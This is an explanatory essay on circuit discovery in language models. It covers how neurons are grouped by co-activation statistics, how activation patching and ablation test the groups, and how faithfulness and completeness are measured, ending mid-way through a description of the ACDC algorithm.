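# Circuit discovery in language models: how neurons are grouped into functional circuits, and whether the circuits generalise

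## Neurons, circuits and what has to be shown

Circuit discovery is the search for the small set of parts in a trained language model that produces a particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" after a plural subject or adding two numbers. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks produce their outputs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and the network learns its abilities without anyone having to understand the mechanisms behind them. To recover a mechanism, a researcher has to break the network into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposal. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often treated the proposal as the conclusion. This mistake is easy to make with groups of neurons, because neurons can belong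 together in several different senses, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Most of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. At each position in the text the model holds a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers or more, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts out as the embedding of the token at that position, and every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account that much later work uses: the residual stream is a running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language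 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where rᵢ is the residual stream after layer i, aᵢ is the output of that layer's attention heads and mᵢ is the output of its MLP. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities.

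Attention heads move information between positions. In "The keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the verb at the position of "cabinet", and a head can bring the information that "keys" is plural to that position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) transforms the vector at each position independently, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) explains.

An MLP layer consists of many hidden units, the MLP neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model on which many circuit studies rely, has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, set out what one neuron does. It has a vector of input weights, w, and a fixed nonlinear function σ converts the dot product of w with the normalised residual stream x into a single number, the activation:

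a = σ(w · x)

The neuron then adds a × v to the residual stream, where v is its output vector. Training fixes v, so only the number a varies from one prompt to another. (Llama models compute the activation from two dot products multiplied together, but the output is still one number times a fixed vector.) In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues made the influential conjecture that w acts as a key that matches some pattern in the preceding text, and v represents the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

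Because contributions to a logit add up, a neuron's direct effect on the prediction can be calculated. Suppose a neuron has activation 3, and the dot product of its output vector with the unembedding vector for "are" is 0.5. Ignoring normalisation, the neuron adds 1.5 to the logit of "are". If it doesn't change another token's logit, the odds of "are" against that token are multiplied by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

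The neuron also has indirect effects, because later heads and neurons take their input from the same sum. Knittel and Pfister show that the input to a later neuron splits into one term for each earlier contributor. Each term is the contributor's activation times the dot product of its output vector with the later neuron's input weights, divided by a normalising factor. When an earlier neuron's activation is positive, it excites the later neuron if the dot product is positive and inhibits it if the dot product is negative. They report that most of these dot products are close to zero, which gives some reason to hope that the connections behind a behaviour are sparse enough to trace.

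### From image models to language models

The idea of a circuit comes from work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One neuron responded to cars, and its input weights showed that it drew on earlier units for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part. *Zoom In* defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons, or directions that combine several neurons, and whose edges are the weights between them. The weights are the same for every image, so a researcher can read such a circuit off the network itself.

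Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to transformers a year later, but only to toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. In the two-layer models they found "induction heads", attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They had made much less progress on MLP neurons, which they called a major weakness of the work because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

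Neurons were hard to interpret because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues had already found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap a little, but the resulting interference does little harm when each property is rarely present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy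 Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in very small networks that had to store five properties in two numbers. The network kept only the two most important properties when all five were usually present, but stored extra ones in overlapping directions when they were rare. Superposition may not explain every polysemantic neuron, however. Bricken and colleagues work through a case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive patterns, each followed by a different token. A neuron that fires for one pattern leaves the model with a loss of about 0.8, and a neuron that fires for two brings it down to about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings even though nothing is in superposition.

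Many researchers therefore switched from neurons to learned features. A feature is a unit of a second network, trained to re-express the language model's activity so that only a few units are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders re-express the model's activations, while transcoders re-express an MLP layer's computation. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of 512 neurons and obtained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Such a dictionary reproduces the original activity only approximately, and both Arora and colleagues and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) have since questioned whether neurons are so much worse than features.

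The nodes of a circuit in a language model can be neurons, learned features, or components, meaning whole attention heads and whole MLP layers. This choice greatly affects the size of the search. The five main models compared in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A circuit of components is much easier to find, but each MLP layer in it combines thousands of neurons that may have little to do with one another.

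The definition of a circuit has also changed. For Arora and colleagues, a circuit is a sparse subgraph of the computation behind a model's behaviour on a specific task or dataset, and its edges represent the causal influence of one node on another. They count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, and they let nodes and edges vary between inputs. This suits transformers, because attention connects different positions in different texts. But unlike a circuit as Olah and colleagues defined it, a circuit found on one set of prompts need not be present on another.

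### Four claims in one sentence

A researcher who reports that certain neurons form a circuit may be claiming any of the following:

- The neurons fire together. They are active on the same inputs more often than chance predicts, which is known as co-activation.
- They cause the same predictions. Interfering with any of them changes the same outputs of the model.
- They play the same role. The same things drive them, and they have the same effects.
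- They do so again on inputs that the researcher did not use to find them.

Suppose a researcher studies a model on two hundred sentences about baking that all end like "Put the tray in the oven and bake for 20". The model predicts "minutes", and four neurons are active at the last token of every sentence.

| Neuron | When it is active | What its output does |
|---|---|---|
| M | After a number that gives a length of time | Raises the logit of "minutes" |
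| D | After any number | Nothing that affects "minutes" |
| O | In sentences about ovens | Excites M and R in a later layer |
| R | After a number that gives a length of time, in recipes only | Raises the logit of "minutes" |

Neurons M and D fire together more often than chance predicts, even in ordinary text, because every length of time written in digits activates both. But only M affects the prediction. Switching off M lowers the logit of "minutes", while switching off D leaves it unchanged. No recording of activations, however long, could reveal this difference, because M and D look equally involved until someone intervenes. Even showing that two neurons tend to fire together requires accounting for how often each fires separately. Two neurons that are each active on half of all text will both be active on a quarter of it by chance alone. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals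 Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar correction. It counts how often two neurons are both influential on a prompt, and scores each pair against what the neurons' separate frequencies would predict.

Neurons M and O fire together and cause the same prediction. If the researcher switches O off, M loses much of its input on these sentences and "minutes" becomes less likely. But O responds to the subject of the sentence and has no direct effect on "minutes", while M combines that information with the number and promotes the word. Because they are successive steps, they belong in the same circuit as separate units. Circuit researchers merge nodes into a single "supernode" when the nodes play the same role, but merging M with O would hide the mechanism the researcher was looking for. Shilov and colleagues do not settle how neurons work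 together in the groups they found in Llama-3.1-8B. Some may carry out successive steps, and others may push repeatedly in the same direction.

Comparing neurons' roles requires looking at both what activates them and how they affect the output. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each candidate for the next token. It often finds neurons that respond to similar input but push the output in opposite directions. For example, a neuron that fired with M but lowered "minutes" whenever M raised it would have the opposite role, even though both neurons affect the same prediction.

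Neurons M and R pass this comparison. On all two hundred sentences, the same words activate both neurons, and both raise the probability of "minutes". But when the researcher tries "The train leaves in 20", only M is active. The neurons have the same role in baking sentences, but testing only those sentences could not have shown that their roles differ elsewhere. The pair also complicates the causal claim, because either neuron can make up for the other. Switching off M alone may leave the probability of "minutes" almost unchanged, so a researcher who tested neurons one at a time could dismiss both. Shilov and colleagues found this pattern in a group of six neurons that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". On the prompts they tested, removing any one of the six did little harm to the prediction, but removing several could disrupt it badly.

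Neurons can have the same effect on the output without firing together, so the four claims are not successive levels that start with co-activation. For example, one neuron might raise "minutes" in recipes and another might raise it in railway timetables. If the two are never active at the same time, a search by co-activation would not pair them. The claim about new inputs can apply to any of the other three. M and D, for instance, will keep firing together in every new recipe, even though D will still make no difference to "minutes".

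The strength of that last claim depends on how new the inputs are. Another two hundred baking sentences from the same template are a mild test, the train sentence is a harder one, and a different task is harder still. Li and Subramani argue that the usual causal criteria, necessity and sufficiency, leave generalisation largely unexamined. They add consistency, which is whether the same units recur from one example of a task to the next, and specificity, which is whether removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit would. Olah and colleagues had made a broader conjecture, that analogous circuits form in separately trained networks, but called their own evidence for it "anecdotal".

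## Recordings of which neurons fire together

The easiest way to look for groups of neurons is to run a model on a lot of text, record how active each unit is and look for units that tend to be active on the same inputs. The researcher changes nothing inside the model and doesn't need to pick a behaviour to explain. The recordings are evidence only that the units are active together. Researchers have nevertheless called the groups "experts", "lobes" and "function modules", which suggests that the groups do something, but only some of the studies have tested whether they do.

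### From activations to groups

A co-activation analysis starts with a matrix of activations, with one row for each unit and one column for each sample of text. The researcher chooses the sample length. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) used blocks of 256 tokens, so two units could count as firing together without ever being active at the same token. Groups found this way are likely to reflect a passage's topic more than how the model chooses the next token.

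The researcher also needs a rule for when a unit counts as active. This is easy if the model's activation function is ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. Other functions, such as GeLU, leave small negative values. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, avoided this problem in the language model BERT-Large by replacing GeLU with ReLU and training the model a little further before recording it.

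The next step is to count, for each pair of units, the samples on which both are active. These raw counts need correcting for how often each unit fires on its own. Suppose that in 1,000,000 prompts, unit A is active on 20,000, unit B is active on 5,000, and both are active on 180. If the two were unrelated, A would be active on 2% of B's prompts, as it is on 2% of all prompts:

expected count = 20,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 100

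The count would vary a little from one set of prompts to another. Its standard deviation is about

√(100 × 0.98 × 0.995) ≈ 9.9

where 0.98 and 0.995 are the shares of prompts on which A and B are inactive. The observed count is therefore (180 − 100) / 9.9 ≈ 8.1 standard deviations above expectation. This number is called a z-score.

Shilov and colleagues count how often two neurons are both influential, rather than how often both are active, and keep a pair only if its z-score is at least 8 and its joint count is at least 5. The z-score threshold needs to be high because the 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B that they searched contain 430,080 MLP neurons, which make about 92 billion pairs. If the counts followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 3 would let through more than 100 million pairs of unrelated neurons. The joint-count threshold helps exclude rarely influential neurons that coincide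 by chance. Two unrelated neurons that are each influential on 100 of 1,000,000 prompts would coincide 0.01 times on average, so a single coincidence is already about 10 standard deviations above expectation.

Li and colleagues tried five ways to turn counts into a measure of similarity, and the choice matters a great deal. The table applies all five to A and B, and to two busy units that are each active on 200,000 of the 1,000,000 prompts and active together on 40,000, exactly the number expected by chance.

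| Measure | How to compute it | A and B | Two unrelated busy units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint count | Prompts on which both are active | 180 | 40,000 |
| Jaccard index | Joint count / prompts on which either is active | 0.007 | 0.111 |
| Dice score | 2 × joint count / sum of the separate counts | 0.014 | 0.200 |
| Overlap coefficient | Joint count / smaller of the separate counts | 0.036 | 0.200 |
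| Simple matching | Share of prompts on which both are active or both inactive | 0.975 | 0.680 |
| Phi coefficient | Correlation between the two on-off records | 0.008 | 0 |
| z-score | (Joint count − expected count) / standard deviation | 8.1 | 0 |

The Jaccard index, the Dice score and the overlap coefficient all rank the unrelated pair far above A and B. Simple matching ranks the pairs correctly, but it does so because A and B are both silent most of the time. They would score 0.975 even if they fired together only 100 times. Only the phi coefficient and the z-score give the unrelated pair a score of zero.

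The phi coefficient also shows how weak the link between A and B is. A z-score instead measures how confident one can be that a link exists, and it grows with the amount of text. If the researcher recorded ten million prompts and every count rose tenfold, the z-score would rise to about 26 while phi stayed at 0.008. Two units can therefore have a very large z-score even if they rarely fire together.

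The similarities then become the weights of the edges in a graph whose nodes are the units. Researchers usually drop the weakest edges. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) uses the correlation between neurons' activations over 1,000 contexts and removes any edge whose correlation is between −0.1 and 0.1. This rule would remove the edge between A and B. A recording that short would be unlikely to reveal their connection anyway, since at the rates above they would fire together only 0.18 times on average.

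Finally, an algorithm divides the graph into groups. The Louvain algorithm, for example, moves units between groups to maximise modularity, which is how far the edge weight inside groups exceeds the amount expected from each unit's total edge weight. The result can depend on the random seed, so *No Clustering, No Routing* runs Louvain 100 times, keeps the division with the highest modularity, and uses a second algorithm as a check. Shilov and colleagues use a related algorithm, Leiden, with a resolution setting that controls the size of the groups. They run it at six settings because no single one suits every mechanism.

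Clustering algorithms like these generally divide noise into groups too, so an analysis that produces twenty groups is no evidence that the model has twenty parts. That evidence has to come from a further test, and the main studies differ a lot in what they tested.

### Four clusterings and their tests

Zhang and colleagues wanted to make models faster. They studied versions of T5, a language model with ReLU neurons, and found that very few neurons are active at once: in T5-Large, 90% of inputs activated less than 5% of them. If neurons that fire together sat in the same group, the model could run a few groups for each input and skip the rest. This would turn an ordinary model into a "mixture of experts", in which a small router decides which parts to use. Their measure of co-activation is

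co-activation(n, m) = Σ hₙ(x) hₘ(x)

where hₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and the sum runs over the inputs on which both activations are positive. A partitioning algorithm then splits each layer into groups of 32 neurons with strong edges inside each group.

The full T5-Large scored 81.3% on RACE, a reading comprehension test. It scored 80.8% when it ran only the most active fifth of the co-activation groups for each input, with the other neurons switched off. When the neurons were grouped at random instead, running the most active fifth of the groups gave 80.0%. The grouping mattered more when a trained router had to predict which groups to run. Co-activation groups then scored 79.0% and random groups 75.0%, but groups that Zhang and colleagues made by clustering the neurons' input weights, without recording any activity, scored 78.7%.

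This was an intervention, since the skipped neurons contributed nothing to the output. It tested whether the groups that the model ran contained the active neurons, which is what matters for speed, but not whether any one group performs a particular function. Zhang and colleagues found that in T5-Small some groups were used on more than 80% of inputs and others on less than 10%, and they concluded that the model has both general and specialised experts. However, their formula does not correct for how often neurons fire. Such formulas tend to group frequently firing neurons together, which may account for some of the division between general and specialised groups.

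Li and colleagues clustered learned features instead of neurons. They ran Gemma-2-2b on 50,000 documents and recorded the activity of about 16,000 features from a sparse autoencoder on layer 12. They then grouped the features with spectral clustering, which aims to keep similarity between groups low compared with similarity within them. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

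Li and colleagues tested these "lobes" against the features' directions in the model's activation space, which the clustering had not used, and found that features that fire together also tend to point in similar directions. Agreement between the lobes and a clustering by direction was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels gave, and a classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction beat one given random directions by 74 standard deviations. The phi coefficient gave the best match of the five measures. These z-scores rule out chance, but they don't measure how close the match is. The two kinds of evidence also aren't fully independent, because features that point in similar directions tend to respond to similar activations. Li and colleagues did not intervene on any lobe.

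Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, cluster the samples along with the neurons. Each of their modules is a set of neurons paired with a set of prompts on which those neurons are unusually active, and every neuron and every prompt belongs to exactly one module. Their algorithm maximises

L = ξ × B

where ξ is the average activation over all pairs of a neuron and a prompt in the same module, after standardising each neuron so that those with large activations don't dominate. B is a balance score: the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, with size measured as neurons times prompts. Without it the best solution might be one huge module and many tiny ones. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It holds the prompts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L, then holds the neurons fixed and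 does the same for the prompts, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten modules, this reached a value of L about 49% higher than the best of five standard clustering methods. That is unsurprising, because only this method maximises L. A heatmap also shows that each module's neurons are most active on that module's prompts, but for the same reason this means little. A classification test is more informative. Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a prompt's category, such as mathematics or translation, from the average activity of each module. It was right on 75.4% of new prompts, compared with 73.4% for the best of the other clustering methods. With fifteen modules, the figures were 82.4% and 79.1%.

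The modules' activity carries information about the kind of prompt, but so does the activity of ordinary clusters. None of these tests changes an activation. Yu and colleagues label one module "Algorithmic Programming" based on the samples that activate it most, but this doesn't show whether the model would get worse at programming without it. The balance score also limits what the method can find, because it favours broad subject areas by design. A harmonic mean of ten sizes can't be more than ten times the smallest, so a group like the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for "an" would greatly reduce L.

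Sun and colleagues went further and did intervene. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), they borrow the idea of a brain atlas and divide a model's learned features into "parcels". They recorded sparse autoencoder features while models processed answers to questions from many benchmarks, and grouped features with similar patterns of response. The cost of putting a feature in a parcel is

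cost = 1 − (cosine similarity to the parcel's average pattern) + 0.01 × (average distance in layers)

so a parcel can span many layers, but a feature ten layers away from the other members has to resemble them somewhat more closely to join. Cosine similarity, like the Jaccard index, favours busy units, and Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by first discarding features that respond to nearly everything. They also discard rare ones. In the Gemma models a feature had to be active on more than 3% of samples, a rule that would exclude both A and B.

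In Gemma2-2B they settled on 270 parcels, which had the best combined score of 30 candidate numbers between 10 and 300. Sixty percent of that score depended on how well a language model could describe the parcels and how little the descriptions overlapped, so the number doesn't purely measure the model's structure. The parcels were coherent, though. The texts that most activated a parcel had an average similarity of 0.64 to one another and 0.43 to the texts that most activated other parcels.

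Sun and colleagues suppressed parcels that they had linked to a capability, and this made the correct answer less likely than suppressing unrelated parcels did. But they had already used the measured effects of interventions to link parcels to capabilities, so they could expect some difference. For harmful requests, they identified parcels whose activity differed between successful refusals and failures to refuse, then increased or decreased that activity. This raised the share of requests that Gemma2-2B refused on one benchmark from 38.3% to 98.6%. Parcels can therefore influence behaviour, but intervening on a whole parcel doesn't show that each of its features belongs there, because a few of them might cause the entire effect.

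### Inferring directed links

Co-activation has no direction. If two units fire together, the first may drive the second, the second may drive the first or something else may drive both. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and estimate direction from the model's weights, by comparing the output direction of each earlier feature with the input direction of each later one. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, try to recover directed links from the recordings. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts each later unit's activation from the activations of all earlier units:

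xⱼ ≈ Σᵢ aᵢⱼ xᵢ

It chooses the coefficients aᵢⱼ that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ Σ |aᵢⱼ|. The penalty, known as the lasso, sets most coefficients to exactly zero. Each nonzero coefficient becomes a link from unit i to unit j.

Regression can rule out some links that pairwise similarity would wrongly suggest. In the earlier example, neuron M fires after numbers that give a length of time, and neuron D fires after any number. If a later neuron P takes its input from M alone, D's activity will still be correlated with P's, because D and M often fire together, and a co-activation graph would connect all three. When the regression includes M, D adds nothing to the prediction of P, so the penalty sets D's coefficient to zero. If the researcher didn't record M, the regression will use D in its place and report a link from D to P that doesn't exist in the model.

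To read the links as causes, one would need several assumptions:

- Earlier units influence later ones and never the reverse. The architecture guarantees this within a single pass through the model.
- The recording includes every common cause of the units in it. Yin and colleagues say that this holds only approximately, because the residual stream also carries the output of everything they left out.
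- Each unit is a linear function of earlier units. Attention, normalisation and activation functions are all nonlinear, so this is an approximation too.
- What the regression fails to predict behaves like random noise. In a language model it can't, because the same prompt always produces the same activations. The leftover is the error of the linear approximation.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge these violations and don't rely on the theorems that would justify interpreting such links as causal. They claim to recover only a "dependency skeleton", a sparse map of which units help to predict which others, and they warn against reading the coefficients as causal effects.

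Yin and colleagues tested the skeleton on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. Across 17 cases, CircuitLasso made 3.16 errors on average, counting both missing and spurious links. A leading method that uses gradients made 2.98 and took three times as long. Yin and colleagues fairly describe CircuitLasso as equally accurate and faster, but neither method was very accurate. Of the 53 true links in the 16 synthetic cases, CircuitLasso missed about 30 and the gradient method about 26. The recordings also came from the combined pairs of original and altered prompts that the gradient method uses, rather than from a random sample of text, so the data contained contrasts designed to expose the circuit.

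The statistical problem is much harder with learned features. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues predicted each feature in one layer from 32,768 features in the layer before, using 8,551 sentences. This gave almost four times as many possible causes as observations, and only the preference for few links makes the problem manageable. Some of the links are plausible. For example, a feature for words ending in "-self" can be traced back through five layers. But the same feature in layer 12 also received a link from a layer 11 feature for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts appear in the same sentences.

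They did check their GPT-2 circuits by ablation, and found them about as faithful as those of SHIFT, an earlier method that selects features by intervening on them. As with the parcels, a good result for the whole doesn't show that each part is correct, since a circuit can preserve the model's performance while containing a link from hunger to "-self".

### Why firing together is not enough

The link from hunger to "-self" illustrates the most common problem with recordings: two units can fire together because they share an input, or just a subject. Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. Suppose a quarter of 1,000,000 prompts are about mathematics, and two neurons are each active on 20,000 of those prompts and no others. If they fire independently within the mathematical prompts, both are active on 20,000 × 20,000 / 250,000 = 1,600 of them. The chance formula for the whole collection predicts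 400. The z-score is about 61, far above any threshold in use, although the neurons share only a response to mathematical text. As with M and D, perhaps only one of them affects the prediction.

A researcher could remove this association by calculating the expected count separately for each subject, but only after thinking of the subject as a possible cause. Text has many other regularities, such as language, style and position in the sentence, and correcting for all of them would eventually remove the genuine links as well.

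Recordings also miss groups of neurons that have the same effect but fire in different contexts, like the two neurons that make "minutes" more likely, one in recipes and the other in railway timetables. If A and B were such a pair, they would never fire together in the recording, where chance predicts 100 coincidences, and their z-score would be about −10. Their co-activation score would mark them as strongly opposed, so a clustering algorithm would tend to keep them apart.

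Counting how often neurons fire together also fails for neurons that are always active. A neuron that fires on all 1,000,000 prompts fires together with B exactly 5,000 times, as chance predicts. The same is true for every other unit, so the neuron can have no edges in the graph, however much the model depends on it. A researcher could use the strength of its activation instead of treating it as on or off, but only if that strength varies. Counting influence avoids this problem when a neuron is active everywhere but influential only on some prompts. Shilov and colleagues do this and compare several ways of scoring influence.

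### The case for recordings

Recordings are still useful because they need only a forward pass through the model, whereas gradient methods also need a backward pass and direct interventions need a new run for each change. In one experiment, Yin and colleagues looked for features that a classifier could use to predict people's professions from their biographies, and then removed those related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908. Accuracy after the removal was 81.5% with CircuitLasso and 77.1% with SHIFT. For a researcher who wants to examine hundreds of thousands of units, recordings may be the only practical way to start.

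Recordings also don't require anyone to define a task or a correct answer. Li and colleagues found a group of features for code and mathematics without looking for one, and a search that began with a list of grammatical tasks would not have found it. The choice of text still affects which groups appear. Yu and colleagues balanced their samples across categories of prompt, and Sun and colleagues took theirs from benchmarks, so it is unsurprising that their groups resemble school subjects and benchmark skills.

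In ReLU models, a recording can show that a neuron did not contribute to the output, with no need for an intervention. A neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so setting it to zero changes nothing. In T5-XLarge, Zhang and colleagues found that 80% of inputs activated less than 3% of the neurons, so for each of those inputs a recording rules out more than 97% of the neurons. Most newer models use activation functions that rarely give exactly zero. In those models, a near-zero activation shows only that the neuron's contribution is probably small.

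## Experiments that switch parts of the model off or swap them

A researcher can test whether a neuron contributes to a prediction by changing its activation, running the rest of the model as usual and checking whether the prediction changes. The prompt and the weights stay the same, so any difference in the output must come from that change. Recordings could not distinguish M from D, the two neurons that fired together before "minutes", but switching off each one does. Results are hard to interpret because they depend on the replacement value and on whether other units can perform the same function.

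### Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with the value that the same unit has on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure, which would work as follows for the baking sentences:

1. Choose a "clean" prompt that produces the behaviour, such as "Put the tray in the oven and bake for 20", and a similar "corrupted" prompt that doesn't, such as "Put the tray in the oven and bake at 20".
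2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite one unit's activation with the saved value. The model computes everything after that unit from the new value.
4. Measure how far the output moves, for example by the difference between the logits of "minutes" and "degrees".
5. Repeat for every unit of interest.

Patching M makes "minutes" less likely, because M is active after a length of time but not after a temperature. Patching D changes nothing, because D is active after any number. Patching O also changes nothing, even though O helps produce "minutes" by exciting M. Both prompts mention an oven, so O has the same activation in both. To find O, the researcher would need a corrupted prompt that doesn't mention an oven.

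Patching therefore finds only units that respond to the difference between the two prompts, which makes it precise when the researcher chooses the prompts well. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the units that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian translation locates the units that represent the language. A unit that shows no effect may still be essential to something the prompts share.

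### Ablation and path patching

Ablation doesn't need a second prompt. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, which is not always a neutral value. If an attention head adds much the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, later layers may depend on that constant, and zeroing the head removes it along with any information about the prompt. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts and so removes only what varies across them. The choice of prompts matters here too. M is active in all two hundred baking sentences, so replacing its activation with its average over them would barely affect "minutes".

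All of these interventions affect everything downstream of the unit. Suppose patching neuron A changes the output, and a later neuron B takes input from A. A might act only through B, or it might act on the output directly while B adjusts the result. Path patching can distinguish these cases because it changes only A's contribution to one chosen receiver. In Wang and colleagues' version, the researcher runs both prompts and saves the activations. In a third run, the researcher replaces the sending head's output, freezes all the other heads at their original values, and records what the receiver would compute. In a fourth run, the researcher inserts that result into the receiver and lets the rest of the model respond normally.

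### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They generated prompts from 15 templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Their corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, so no name was the obvious answer.

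They worked backwards from the output. Path patching from each head to the logits picked out three heads in the last layers that raised the correct name. These "Name Mover Heads" attend to a name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that determine where the Name Mover Heads attend, then for the heads that influence those, and so on. The circuit they arrived at has 26 heads in seven classes:

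| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction Heads | Detect the same repetition with the help of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | Make the Name Mover Heads pay less attention to "John" |
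| Name Mover Heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Raise "Mary" when the Name Mover Heads are off |

Wang and colleagues also used corrupted prompts to show that the S-Inhibition Heads mostly pass on the position of the repeated name, rather than the name itself. When they patched in these heads' outputs from a prompt with different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the information about the name but reversed its position, the difference fell to −0.99, which means the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

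Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads together, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential ones Backup Name Mover Heads. They suggest that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

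The circuit contains no MLP neurons, because Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running in all their main experiments. Knocking out any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLP layers whose role the study did not explain.

### Tests for a whole circuit

A circuit is necessary if removing it substantially changes the model's prediction. It is sufficient if the prediction largely survives when the researcher keeps the circuit and removes the other units under test. Faithfulness puts a number on sufficiency:

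faithfulness = F(C) / F(M)

where F is the average logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit with everything else ablated. Wang and colleagues' circuit had a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so its faithfulness was 87%.

Researchers also call a single unit "sufficient" if restoring its clean activation in a corrupted run brings back the behaviour, but this is a much weaker property. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. If a researcher kept the neuron and removed the head, the neuron would not fire.

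A faithful circuit can also leave out parts that the model uses. If the model has two routes to the answer, a circuit with one of them may score 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a test of completeness, which requires that for every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small

where C ∖ K is the circuit without K, and M ∖ K is the full model without K. Suppose C leaves out the backup heads and K consists of the Name Mover Heads. Removing K cripples the circuit but not the model, which can still use the backups, so the gap is large.

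Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps. But when they built subsets one node at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, which showed that the circuit was incomplete even though it was faithful. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful, but it failed even the easier completeness tests.

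"Completeness" now has a second meaning. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) follows recent work that removes the whole circuit from the model and treats a large change in output as evidence of completeness. This takes much less compute than testing subsets, but it actually tests whether the circuit is necessary. A circuit could pass while missing a part that is useless without the rest of the circuit.

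### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of skilled work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Represent the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. Choose a set of clean prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts and a threshold τ.
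2. Start with the whole graph G as the candidate circuit H, and begin at the output node.
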